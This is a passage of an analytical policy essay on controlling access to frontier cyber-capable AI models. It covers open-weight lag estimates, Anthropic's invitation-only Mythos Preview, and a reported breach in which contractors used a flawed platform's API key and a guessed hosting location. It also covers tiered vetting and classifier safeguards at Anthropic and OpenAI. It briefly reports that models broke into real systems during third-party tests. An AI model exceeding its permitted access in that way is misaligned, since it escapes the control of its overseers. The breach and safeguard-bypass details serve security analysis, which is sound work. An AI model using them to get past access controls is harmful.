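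Licences may matter more for the largest models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, attached stricter terms to its Kimi K3 model than to Kimi K2. Alibaba restricts commercial use of a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion weights but releases a version with 27 billion under a permissive licence. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* describes a configuration for running it that uses 64 or more accelerators. Few anonymous hobbyists have that many. The businesses that do mostly have registered addresses, customers and lawyers, so a licence constrains them to some extent.

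### How far open-weight models lag behind

How much a perimeter protects depends on how long other developers take to publish a model that does the same things.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has tested individual Chinese models. CAISI (2026) covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the strongest open-weight model in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later cyber estimate. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports the engineer Sebastian Raschka's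 comparison of release dates using one fixed index.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and on cyber tasks | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
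| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |
| HeadTopics on Raschka, December 2026 | Open models on the day of release | Roughly 2 to 6 months |

The figures for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, are differences between release dates. CAISI matched the model overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

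Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, it matched a closed model from five months earlier. CAISI, which included some non-public tests, found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. A developer can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, deliberately or not, but can't easily do so for questions it has never seen. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. I would not put much weight on the exact factor, because it comes from a modest collection of benchmarks, but CAISI's result also suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap.

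The estimated lag also depends on the statistical rule. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This rule is lenient towards the open model, which counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled comparisons. If Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

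Raschka's figures are lower partly because he measures each open model on its release day, when the gap is smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 at release, but by 3 December no better open model had appeared and the gap had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI's daily average includes this growth between open releases.

None of these methods can include closed models that outsiders haven't been able to test. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public scores, and notes that the leading companies don't always release their best models. A tightly restricted model may therefore be further ahead than the averages suggest.

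Averages can also hide the ability that matters most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

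Restricting access to a frontier model therefore delays wider access to its capabilities by months, and the length of the delay depends on the capability. Four to eight months is a reasonable range for the average delays in 2026. The delay could be longer for a particular dangerous skill, and it is hard to know in advance when it will end. It is also longer for anyone who needs to run the model on a single machine, because the best open-weight models don't fit on one.

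### Whether the months are worth having

The case against closed access is that people a provider excludes can avoid its safeguards altogether by using an equivalent open-weight model. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI gave it, and even if it had, anyone with the weights could remove the refusals. AISI also estimated that a long simulated attack cost about 46 dollars with GLM-5.2, compared with 85 dollars for the Claude models it resembled.

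Restrictions also get in the way of defenders. When Hugging Face came under attack in 2026, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT. It used a GLM model instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, as quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The problem in this case was that safeguards blocked a legitimate user, which a provider could fix without publishing the weights, by vetting defenders and giving them fewer restrictions.

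AISI argues the opposite, describing the lag as preparation time in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A company that finds and fixes a flaw in those months remains protected from it, even if an open model later matches the one that found it. The frontier also keeps moving, so access restrictions that protect each model for only six months still keep the newest six months of progress out of general circulation.

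This works only if defenders get access early and act quickly. Papadatos, who opposes open release of dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. He was replying to Delangue, but his point is also a problem for AISI's argument, because a slow hospital may waste the months it gains. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had already found the flaws and published the fixes, but users were still exposed because the fixes had not yet reached them.

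The value of a delay also depends on whether the problem can be fixed. Software can be patched, but knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon can't. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models it tested. This comparison measures how readily the models answer, not how accurately, so it doesn't show that the answers would help anyone. If a future open-weight model did give dangerous help, the delay would have been useful mainly to governments that had used it to prepare other defences.

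On balance the months seem worth having for cyber capabilities, provided that the provider uses them to equip defenders.

The lag depends partly on how companies with closed models protect them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain some of the recent catching up. The lag depends even more on whether a few developers keep publishing their weights. Meta, which built its reputation in AI on the Llama models, did not release the weights of its 2026 model, Muse Spark. In July 2026 the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, and by the end of that week 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. If the leading Chinese developers also withheld their weights, closed models would gain a longer lead even if no company improved its access controls.

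## Claude Mythos Preview and access by invitation

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it to selected organisations to use in securing their own systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to give defenders the capability some months before attackers could get something similar, which put the argument for preparation time into practice. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of uninvited people gained access on the day of the announcement.

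### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also chained several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The software's maintainers have since fixed the flaws in all three examples.

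Anthropic picked these examples itself, but the claim has some outside support. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing".

Anthropic wanted many people to use models this capable eventually. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to refine these on a less risky model. In June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards that were good enough. They are difficult to build because a security team looking for a flaw to fix and a criminal looking for a flaw to exploit may send the same request. Until a classifier could tell the two apart, Anthropic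 limited access to users it chose to trust.

### Who received an invitation

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* points out that the public had no full list of them. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

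Anthropic's staff selected organisations by judging how much damage an attack on their software could do. The company later estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The only application route it announced for the model in April was for maintainers of open-source software.

Partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and simulating attacks on their systems. They would also share what they learned with one another "to the extent they’re able". Anthropic promised up to 100 million dollars in usage credits and a public report within 90 days. After the credits ran out, partners would pay 25 dollars per million tokens sent to the model and 125 dollars per million tokens it produced. The announcement only outlines the partners' duties and mentions no penalty for breaking them. A server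 can check a partner's key but not whether the partner intends to repair a flaw, so the limit on purpose depended mostly on the partners' good faith and on what they stood to lose.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April, citing two unnamed sources, that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no access to the model, although the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it and the Commerce Department's CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA helps to protect American infrastructure, from banks to power plants. An Anthropic official had told Axios that the company briefed CISA on the model's capabilities. It is unclear whether CISA asked for access and Anthropic refused, or whether the agency, which had lost more than a third of its workforce, was slow to ask. Both CISA and Anthropic declined to comment.

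Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon doesn't explain CISA's omission very well. The Department of Defense had declared the company a supply chain risk, but the NSA, which is part of that department, had the model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that by 16 April the White House was already discussing wider federal use with Anthropic. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports that CISA received full access in June, about two months after the launch. Even then, the White House's cyber office had not set clear parameters for how the agency should use the model.

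### Two weeks of unauthorised use

Bloomberg's report, published on 21 April, relied on documents and on a person who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. The users belonged to a private Discord channel whose members gathered information about unreleased AI models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). By these accounts, the group used a contractor's legitimate access and guessed where Anthropic hosted the model.

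Anthropic confirmed much less, saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* adds that as of 22 April the company had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems. According to VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the access had ended, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities.

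In August Anthropic described what was probably the same incident in its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers of its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarise it. In April an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to write and rate training material, were using models outside their assigned work. The contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key. Neither summary connects this incident to the Discord group, but the month, the type of supplier and the two weeks of access to Mythos Preview all fit.

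| | The group's account, as reported in April | Anthropic in April | Anthropic in August, on what is probably the same incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 April, the day of the announcement | Not confirmed | The route was open for several weeks, with Mythos Preview reachable for about two |
| End | The group still had access when Bloomberg reported | Not confirmed | Within 90 minutes of Anthropic learning of it |
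| People | A handful of forum members, one of them a contractor | Under investigation | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Use | Harmless tasks such as building simple websites | Not confirmed | Work outside the contractors' assignments |
| Reach | Other unreleased Anthropic models as well | No evidence of access beyond the vendor environment | Several models, but no weights, customer data or core networks |

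If this was one incident, the unauthorised use lasted from 7 April until about 21 April. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, but he was repeating Bloomberg's report, which may have been out of date by then. Anthropic deserves credit for responding quickly to the tip, but its reliance on one is less reassuring, because a provider can see every request that reaches its servers.

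The claim that the group only built websites comes from the group and its contacts. Anthropic might be able to check it against its records, but a reader of the press coverage cannot. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too. That is possible, since a foreign intelligence service would have more skill and less reason to show a journalist its access, but the incident provides no evidence that one had tried.

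### Which layer failed

The server recognised the credential and answered the request, much as it did for the researcher who left the hypothetical laboratory with a working key. Anthropic had chosen the invited organisations carefully, but the group got in through a company that worked for Anthropic rather than an invited organisation. That supplier was in effect deciding which individuals should hold a credential.

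Anthropic left many of these decisions to outside vendors. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026 through the platforms the company uses to collect human feedback. The vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic later conceded that a malicious applicant could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. The figure counts everyone on the platforms, whether or not they could have reached Mythos Preview, but it gives some idea of how many people Anthropic trusted without choosing them itself.

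These people also faced fewer safeguards than ordinary customers. For those eleven months, a setting intended for internal use turned off both the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the logging of their warnings. Anthropic later had one of its models search the saved transcripts. Anthropic staff read the 62 flagged conversations that did not come from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

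People have explained the April breach in two ways. One is that a technical control was missing. A secret location stops protecting a model as soon as somebody guesses it. A server can instead keep a list of the accounts that may use each model and refuse all others, even if they have the right location and a genuine key. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes a specialist who suggested that the group had needed very little technical effort, which fits this explanation.

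The other explanation is poor supplier management. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) emphasises that the group used well-known techniques and recommends closer scrutiny of AI vendors. On this view, Anthropic should have known who worked for its suppliers, what those workers could access and how quickly the suppliers would notice abuse. The group's guess also drew on information from an earlier data leak at a second supplier, the AI training start-up Mercor, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

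Three kinds of evidence would help to decide between these explanations:

- The permissions attached to the key on 7 April. If nobody at the vendor had a reason to use Mythos Preview and the server answered anyway, a check was missing. If some of the vendor's staff were working on the model, a list of approved accounts would have let the key through, and the fault lies with whoever let the wrong people use it.
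- The records of where the requests came from. If forum members sent them from their own computers, Anthropic could have stopped them by tying the key to the vendor's machines. If the contractor typed the requests and showed the others the answers, that control would have done nothing.
- The vendor's contract and screening files. These would show whether Anthropic had demanded background checks, a ban on sharing and prompt reports of misuse, and whether it ever checked that the vendor complied.

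According to the August account, the contractors used models outside their assigned work, which suggests that the key gave access to more than it should have. But they obtained the key through a flaw, and its proper holder may have been entitled to all of that access. In that case, a list of approved accounts would not have helped, and the platform itself needed fixing. Either way, a technical weakness let them in, so the first explanation seems somewhat stronger. Better vetting might not have excluded a curious contractor with no criminal record, but limiting the key to the models needed for one task would have reduced the damage whoever held it. Supplier management better explains why so many people were in a position to try, and perhaps why nobody at the vendor raised the alarm.

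The breach also hurt Anthropic politically, because the company was suing the Department of Defense over the supply chain label. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's case rested partly on the claim that it rigorously controls access to its most capable models.

### What changed, and who joined

Anthropic closed the contractors' route on the day it learned of it, according to the August account. Its broader security changes are harder to link to the breach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April, before Bloomberg's report, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before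 communicating. Anthropic attributes the drive to the growing use of AI agents and to Mythos becoming a target for well-resourced attackers, and doesn't mention the contractors.

Anthropic's new rules for outside organisations also followed a different incident. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests run by a third party. It then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep API keys outside the test environment and monitor the model continuously. It was also preparing similar practices for partners using Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. These rules might not have stopped the Discord group, but they extend Anthropic's requirements to activity inside other companies' systems, where the April breach took place.

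ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is also moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Someone misusing a stolen key may send requests that look harmless individually, and a longer record makes the pattern easier to see. Customers whose agreements now bar Anthropic from keeping their data would lose some privacy.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announces the addition of about 150 organisations to the programme's original 50 or so. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. They included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, as well as vendors whose code many others depend on. Lindner had warned in April that thousands of people inside the first 40 companies probably had access already, and that each addition made a leak more likely. The security requirements may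 reduce the risk from each new member, but Anthropic still has to trust more people.

The new members came from more than 15 countries, which Anthropic did not name. Banks were among those keen to get an early look at the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Anthropic says conversations with governments influenced the expansion. A foreign government or bank could benefit without joining, because some of the new members maintain software used around the world, but it would depend on those members to find the flaws and send out the fixes.

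Anthropic also wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. No company could select that many by hand. On 6 October, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three access tiers, and announced that Glasswing members would move into the Specialized Access tier.

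The original members could expect only a short lead. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models lag the frontier by six to seven months on cyber tasks, which would put a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview at around October or November. The first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by June, but people still had to verify and report them, then write and install fixes, which Anthropic considered the new bottleneck.

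## The same model at different levels of access

Claude Mythos Preview was available only by invitation, which excluded almost everyone, including people who only wanted help with ordinary programming. In June 2026, Anthropic released its successor under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 passes requests on certain subjects to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 answers some of them itself.

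Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, describes the September pair as identical apart from Mythos's more permissive safeguards. The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly outside their target subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards are meant to block offensive hacking, and in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 the classifiers kept the model from making any progress on such tasks, although nobody in those tests tried to evade them.

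OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI vets defenders through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of its Daybreak security products. The programme has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for everyday defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced security testing.

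OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a few testers first and then to Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI, by the end of November Blue members could still use them only inside an organisation that it had also approved for Red. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, users need Red itself.

### Safeguards around the model and inside it

A developer can screen requests with a separate classifier or train the model to refuse some of them. It can switch off the classifier for one account, but trained refusals are part of the model's weights.

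OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models complied with requests for advanced work, such as linking several exploits together. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with 1.5 per cent of requests with all safeguards on, and 2.0 per cent with Blue access, which removes the safeguards around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training that OpenAI offers only through Red access, complied with 95.0 per cent. OpenAI ran the test itself, but the difference is large. Switching off the classifiers had very little effect on compliance for the most sensitive work, so OpenAI trained a different model for it.

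The specialised Cyber models are therefore separate models, but Astra seems closer to Anthropic's arrangement. An approved Red user selects the same model name and turns on a setting. OpenAI says this setting doesn't change the model, but doesn't explain how it loosens Astra's trained refusals. The setting might add a hidden instruction stating that the user is approved, but this is a guess.

### What happens to a request

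Suppose an engineer asks a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, so her company can judge how urgently it needs to install the fix.

**The server looks up her account's status.** At Anthropic, approval gives her organisation a "grant", which an administrator must assign to a workspace (a group of users within the organisation), according to *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. At OpenAI, an administrator turns on Daybreak for a project or a group of users, and she must also switch it on in the request. If she forgets, she gets the standard safeguards. The companies document these settings but not the lookup, which is a safe inference because the server has to determine which safeguards to apply. OpenAI warns that changes to a project can take about 15 minutes to take effect, which suggests that its servers use a stored copy of the settings.

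**Classifiers screen the request according to that status.** Anthropic says its programme adjusts the safeguards by tier, and it promised "reduced blocking classifiers" when it announced the three tiers. Neither company publishes the mechanism. A classifier might score each request and use a higher blocking threshold for approved users, or the provider might switch off whole categories of blocking for them.

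OpenAI also makes the safeguards stricter for some users. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, and OpenAI uses more context when monitoring high-risk users. These users never applied for a tier, and *Path to Astra* doesn't say how OpenAI assesses them.

**According to the companies' documentation, a user may get an answer, a refusal or a weaker model.** When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no such switch. OpenAI lists outcomes including a delay, an error message and a fallback model. The model may also refuse a request that the classifiers let through.

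**The provider keeps a record.** By default, Anthropic retains data from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, and it logs each time staff look at that data. Some customers are exempt from retention. Anthropic's vetting programme normally requires that people can review automated safety flags, so most customers can't yet use the programme through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. OpenAI describes monitoring and later detection of abuse, but Daybreak approval doesn't change a customer's existing retention settings. It is therefore only an inference that OpenAI keeps a full record of the engineer's exchange, and that inference may be wrong for customers whose contracts forbid storage.

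### The classifier enforces a vetting decision

In NDTV's *Anthropic Opens Up Its Most Powerful AI Model To All*, Anthropic's Dianne Penn gives the example of a college student who asks Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in code. Fable 5 would pass the request to Opus 4.8. An engineer at a Project Glasswing company could send the same request to Mythos 5, the stronger model, and get an answer. The classifier recognises the subject of both requests, but which model answers depends on Anthropic's decision about the sender.

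AppSec Santa (2026) describes an independent security researcher who ran into Claude's safeguards in the morning, applied to Anthropic's programme, and was approved that afternoon. The researcher's skills and intentions presumably did not change in between.

The classifier can't determine whether the owner of a computer system has agreed to let someone attack it, and vetting doesn't establish this for each request either. Anthropic asks companies that test their own systems to confirm that somebody with authority approves every test in advance. The approval then covers the team, and the server can't check that the team is attacking the right target.

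Vetting also affects only some requests. Fintable (2026) reproduces an email in which Anthropic says it will keep blocking ransomware development even for approved customers. Other prohibited activities include extortion and mass destruction of data. Approval for cyber work doesn't lift the biology safeguards. Anthropic runs a separate programme for life scientists affected by those.

### Who qualifies, and on what evidence

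Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* sets out who can join each of the programme's three tiers. In the table below, a red team is a group that attacks computer systems with permission in order to find their weaknesses.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | Who decides, and target time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the security work | Anthropic, two days |
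| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of testing experience, such as an accreditation or a redacted report | Anthropic, two weeks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow | Anthropic in collaboration with the US government, no target |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Identity or organisation details, and the intended use | OpenAI, no target given |
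| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Organisation details, security capabilities and the intended use | OpenAI, no target given |

Anthropic is much more specific about evidence. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

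OpenAI lists general factors for approval, including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Because the last factor concerns usefulness, OpenAI could reject a trustworthy applicant whose work it considers less important. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Both companies largely let customers choose the individual users. Anthropic approves an organisation, and its administrator adds the users. In the upper two tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application, and the organisation must attest that it carries out background checks. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's Console, where customers manage their API access, all its workspaces automatically lose the special access until it removes someone.

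Other technical controls deal with stolen or shared credentials. Under Anthropic's Defense Access, an API key in the Console could last at most seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the tier allows no API keys. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn off API keys and connect in other ways. OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model, only from network addresses on an approved list. These controls would have stopped the researcher who left the hypothetical laboratory with a working key much sooner, but they do not stop an employee from misusing the model at work.

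OpenAI relies heavily on hardware for individual members, who need a physical security key that makes it harder for someone else to use their account. The key stores a login secret that nobody can copy to another device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members also go through a government ID check.

### Refusals, appeals and withdrawal

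Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Someone who qualifies only for a lower tier can use that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. Approved users can report a wrongly blocked request through a form, and Anthropic's staff review that block.

OpenAI's support staff can't reverse a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Applicants can try again if the verification page offers another attempt. Neither company's help pages describe an appeal to anyone outside the company.

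Both companies can withdraw access at their own discretion. Anthropic says it may do so if it sees activity that violates its policies. The contract on OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, a Lithuanian version of its application page with the legal terms in English, is broader and lets OpenAI suspend a customer without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. False information on the form counts as a serious breach, and customers must report changes. They must also cover third-party claims if someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms, and the main agreement's limits on their liability don't apply. This liability gives a large company a strong financial reason to supervise its staff, but matters much less to a criminal using a shell company with no assets.

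Individuals can also lose OpenAI's approval for technical reasons, for example by removing their only qualifying security key. Adding a new key doesn't restore access automatically, because they have to verify their identity again and OpenAI reviews the new application. In one case, OpenAI corrected a technical error in its own verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts, apologised, and asked their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

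### Ten thousand applicants

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A worked example with invented numbers shows why even a good check makes many mistakes.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1 per cent of them, or 100, have bad intentions. If the check catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the other 9,900, the provider admits 10 bad actors and turns away 495 legitimate applicants.

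About 85 per cent of the 585 people the check rejects are legitimate, because honest applicants are so numerous that the small share wrongly rejected outnumbers the large share of bad applicants correctly rejected. The check is still useful, since about one in 940 of the people it admits has bad intentions, compared with one in 100 applicants.

| Assumptions | Bad actors admitted | Legitimate applicants turned away |
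|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 495 |
| A stricter check that catches 95% and wrongly rejects 10% | 5 | 990 |
| The original check, but only 0.1% of applicants are ill-intentioned | 1 | About 500 |
| The original check, with one more attempt for everyone rejected | 19 | About 25 |

The stricter check keeps out five more bad actors and turns away another 495 legitimate applicants. Allowing a second attempt lets in almost all the legitimate applicants who were first turned away, but nearly doubles the number of bad actors who get in. The last row assumes that the second check is independent of the first, which is unrealistic because someone who submits the same weak evidence will probably fail again. Reapplying should therefore let in fewer additional applicants of both kinds than the table shows.

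The ten bad actors could easily do more damage than the 495 rejections. One criminal with a model that writes working exploits can attack many organisations, while a rejected researcher can still use the generally available models. But some of the rejected researchers would have found flaws that now remain unfixed. The provider can reduce the damage from mistaken approvals by monitoring members and cancelling their access, though a patient attacker may look much like a professional tester for a while. The example also treats each application as one person, but at Red Team Access one mistaken approval could admit as many as 75 people.

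### Complaints about who gets in

Defenders complained about the safeguards before they complained about the application forms. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. Anthropic's Penn had acknowledged, according to TechSpot, that Fable 5 would send some harmless requests to the older model, and the company argued that a wider release required this much caution.

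Tiers can reduce those refusals, but one objection is that they unfairly favour large or American organisations and shut out independent researchers. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders can use the best tools. A security firm that fails the check may lose business to one that passes. One practitioner, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, compared Anthropic's programme to the checks banks run on customers, and wondered whether it was meant to prevent harm or to protect Anthropic from liability.

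The published rules partly support the objection. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's two higher tiers or for Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. A large company can prove its security programme with an annual report or certificate it already has, while a new two-person firm may have to wait until it has been registered for a year.

The American advantage is harder to assess. The US government was among the first testers with full access to Astra's cyber abilities, and OpenAI declined to name the others, according to Fortune (2026). Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic does admit foreign organisations. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access to Mythos Preview, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). However, Anthropic reviews every application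 for Specialized Access with the US government, so a foreign electricity company that wants this tier may have to let US officials see how it plans to attack its own grid. Anthropic's help page doesn't name the agency involved or state whether that agency can veto an application.

The companies reply that they want to reach many more defenders. Anthropic wrote in June that future expansions of Glasswing would cover organisations in the US and overseas and give priority to maintainers of critical open-source software, among others. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The company has since opened Defense Access, which includes Mythos models, to individual researchers. OpenAI argues that "defenders everywhere need democratized access" and offers Blue to individuals.

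Both companies also let approved firms use the models on behalf of others. Anthropic allows a security firm to use its model in work for clients who never send requests to the model or see its raw output. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes partners that build the company's cyber models into their own products and services. A small hospital that can pay such a firm could benefit from the models without passing any check itself.

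These replies are fairly convincing for everyday defence, and the case of the researcher whom Anthropic approved within a day supports them. They are weaker for independent researchers who develop exploits to prove that a flaw is serious. At OpenAI, such a researcher can get Blue, but has to join an organisation approved for Red to get reduced refusals on Astra. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals to Blue. Anthropic's Defense Access covers checking whether a reported flaw is real, but developing exploits requires Red Team Access. For that work, the researcher has to find an approved employer or register a firm that can meet the requirements.

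## Anthropic's ban on users and companies from China

Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies anywhere else. The ban applies to ordinary programming help as much as to advanced security work. It depends on the user's location, which a server can detect only roughly, and on who owns the user's company, which a server can't detect at all.

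### From a list of countries to a rule about owners

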